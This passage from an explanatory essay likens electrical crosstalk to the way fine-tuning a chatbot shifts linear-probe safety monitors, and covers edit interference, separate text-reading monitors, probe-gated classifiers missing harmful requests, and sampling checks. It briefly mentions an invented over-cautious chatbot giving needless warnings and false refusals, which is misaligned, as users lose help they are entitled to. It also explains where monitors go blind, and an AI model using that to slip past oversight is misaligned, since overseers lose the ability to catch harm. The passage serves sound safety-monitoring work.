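The formula extends to a linear probe that reads the matrix's output directly. If the probe has weights w, its score for subject j changes by the sum of p(kᵢ, kⱼ)(w · δᵢ). With p = 0.95, an edit that lowers the score for Mayakovsky by 0.4 would lower the score for Bukovsky by 0.38. The formula would be only an approximation for a probe in a later layer, and Hu and colleagues did not test any probes.

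Hu and colleagues conclude that overlap is the fundamental reason why models deteriorate after dozens or hundreds of edits. Their derivation shows how edits can interfere, but measuring overlaps doesn't establish how much of the damage they cause. They also say that interference accumulates linearly, which is too pessimistic if edits are unrelated. The overlaps they measured average about zero, so positive and negative effects would partly cancel. After 100 edits, the total would be about 10 times the effect of a typical edit, not 100 times.

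### Where the comparisons break down

Hardware engineers can rely on several properties of coupling that neural networks may lack.

| | Can a diagram reveal it? | Does it fall with distance? | Is it fixed between changes? | Can isolation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk between wires | Yes, from the physical layout | Yes | Yes, unless the wires move | Mostly, with shields and spacing |
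| Shared ground or supply | Yes, if it includes the return paths | No, it depends on the shared resistance | Mostly, though connections corrode | Yes, with separate returns or supplies |
| Control loops | Which loops interact, but seldom how much | Not reliably | Only near one operating condition | Partly, by decoupling |
| Common-cause failure | Only the shared parts it shows | For floods and fires, not for design flaws | No, since maintenance can add new causes | Partly, with different designs |
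| Fine-tuned neural network | Only which layers can affect a signal | Not physical distance | No | Not while the monitor reads the changed model |

A diagram of a chatbot's layers shows for certain only that changes above a probe's layer can't affect the probe's score on stored prompts. Nearly every weight below that layer can affect the score, and the diagram doesn't show how much. A circuit's wiring diagram is more useful because most pairs of components have no significant connection.

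Similarity of meaning is only sometimes a good substitute for distance. It works for the two Vladimirs but not for the operating systems, unless their shared subject counts as similarity. Duan's privacy probes lost about as much accuracy after safety training as after privacy training. An operator who tested only the monitors closest in subject to a fix would have missed the loss caused by safety training.

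The third column matters most because one fix to a neural network can change how strongly the next affects the monitor. In the motor example, drawing another 2 A tomorrow shifts the ground by the same 0.1 V, because current doesn't alter the wire's resistance. Now consider a small network whose output is p × q, with a probe that measures p. Both weights start at 1, and each fix is one training step, which lowers each weight by 0.2 times the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope for p is q, so the first step lowers the probe's reading by 0.2. It also lowers q to 0.8, so a second step under the same rule lowers the reading by only 0.16.

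Real networks have many more weights, and the coupling between a fix and a monitoring signal can change direction as well as size. Measuring the side effect of one fix doesn't reliably predict the side effect of the next, whereas a single measurement of resistance can predict the error for any current. Control loops are the closest comparison because their gains change with operating conditions, and engineers remeasure the gains when this happens.

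### A separate monitor as isolation

The closest equivalent to electrical isolation is a separate text-reading model whose weights don't change when the company fixes the chatbot. With any randomness turned off, it gives the same output for the same text before and after the fix. If it reads only users' requests, the fix can't directly affect it.

Giving a monitor its own weights prevents a fix to the chatbot from changing the monitor directly, but the fix can still change the monitor's input if the monitor reads the chatbot's answers. For example, a monitor that had learned to treat the chatbot's warnings as a sign of a risky request would raise fewer alarms once the chatbot stopped giving needless warnings.

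This isolation is expensive. Kramár and colleagues noted that a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. The monitor also can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the text, and it has less evidence when the chatbot writes out less of its reasoning.

Using a linear probe to choose which exchanges to send to the second model, as Anthropic does, saves compute but reintroduces some of the coupling. In the invented example of the over-cautious chatbot, the probe missed 420 harmful requests per week after the fix, up from 300. A second classifier behind the probe would never receive those requests, however well isolated it was.

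Sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the classifier would restore an independent check. If the company sampled 5% of them and the classifier recognised every harmful request, the number found in the sample each week would rise from about 15 to 21. That number varies by several from week to week, so it would take about a month to be reasonably sure of the change. The company would run the classifier on roughly 6% of its traffic instead of all of it.

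### Practices that carry over, and guarantees that don't

After repairing a sensor or its wiring, an engineer recalibrates it. The equivalent for a probe is to reset its threshold on stored benign prompts. Engineers also check instruments that the repair wasn't supposed to affect. After a fix for false refusals, a company can likewise test every monitor, including those for privacy or dishonesty.

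Using different kinds of sensors also helps with neural networks. A flood that ruins three identical thermometers may spare a different type of thermometer mounted elsewhere. Similarly, a probe, a text monitor with separate weights, and human grading of answers are less likely to fail together than three probes on one layer.

The lecture notes *Module 6* recommend tuning each control loop while the others are in manual mode, then switching them all on and checking again. A company could similarly test each fix alone before testing them all together. The combined test is essential, because the fixes' combined side effects may differ from the sum of those measured separately.

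The notes also suggest detuning a loop, which means making its controller less aggressive. *Interaction* shows that, with static decoupling, engineers can make the interaction as small as they want by using sufficiently slow controllers. Fine-tuning offers no similar guarantee at the lengths developers use. An extremely small change to the weights must have a small effect, but Shire and Kim's shortest training runs damaged the threshold most.

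Hardware faults of this kind are also easy to reverse, because the sensor's ground returns to normal once the motor is off. A company can similarly switch off steering or detach an adapter. To undo ordinary fine-tuning, it has to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which brings back the probe's old readings on stored prompts but also the false refusals.
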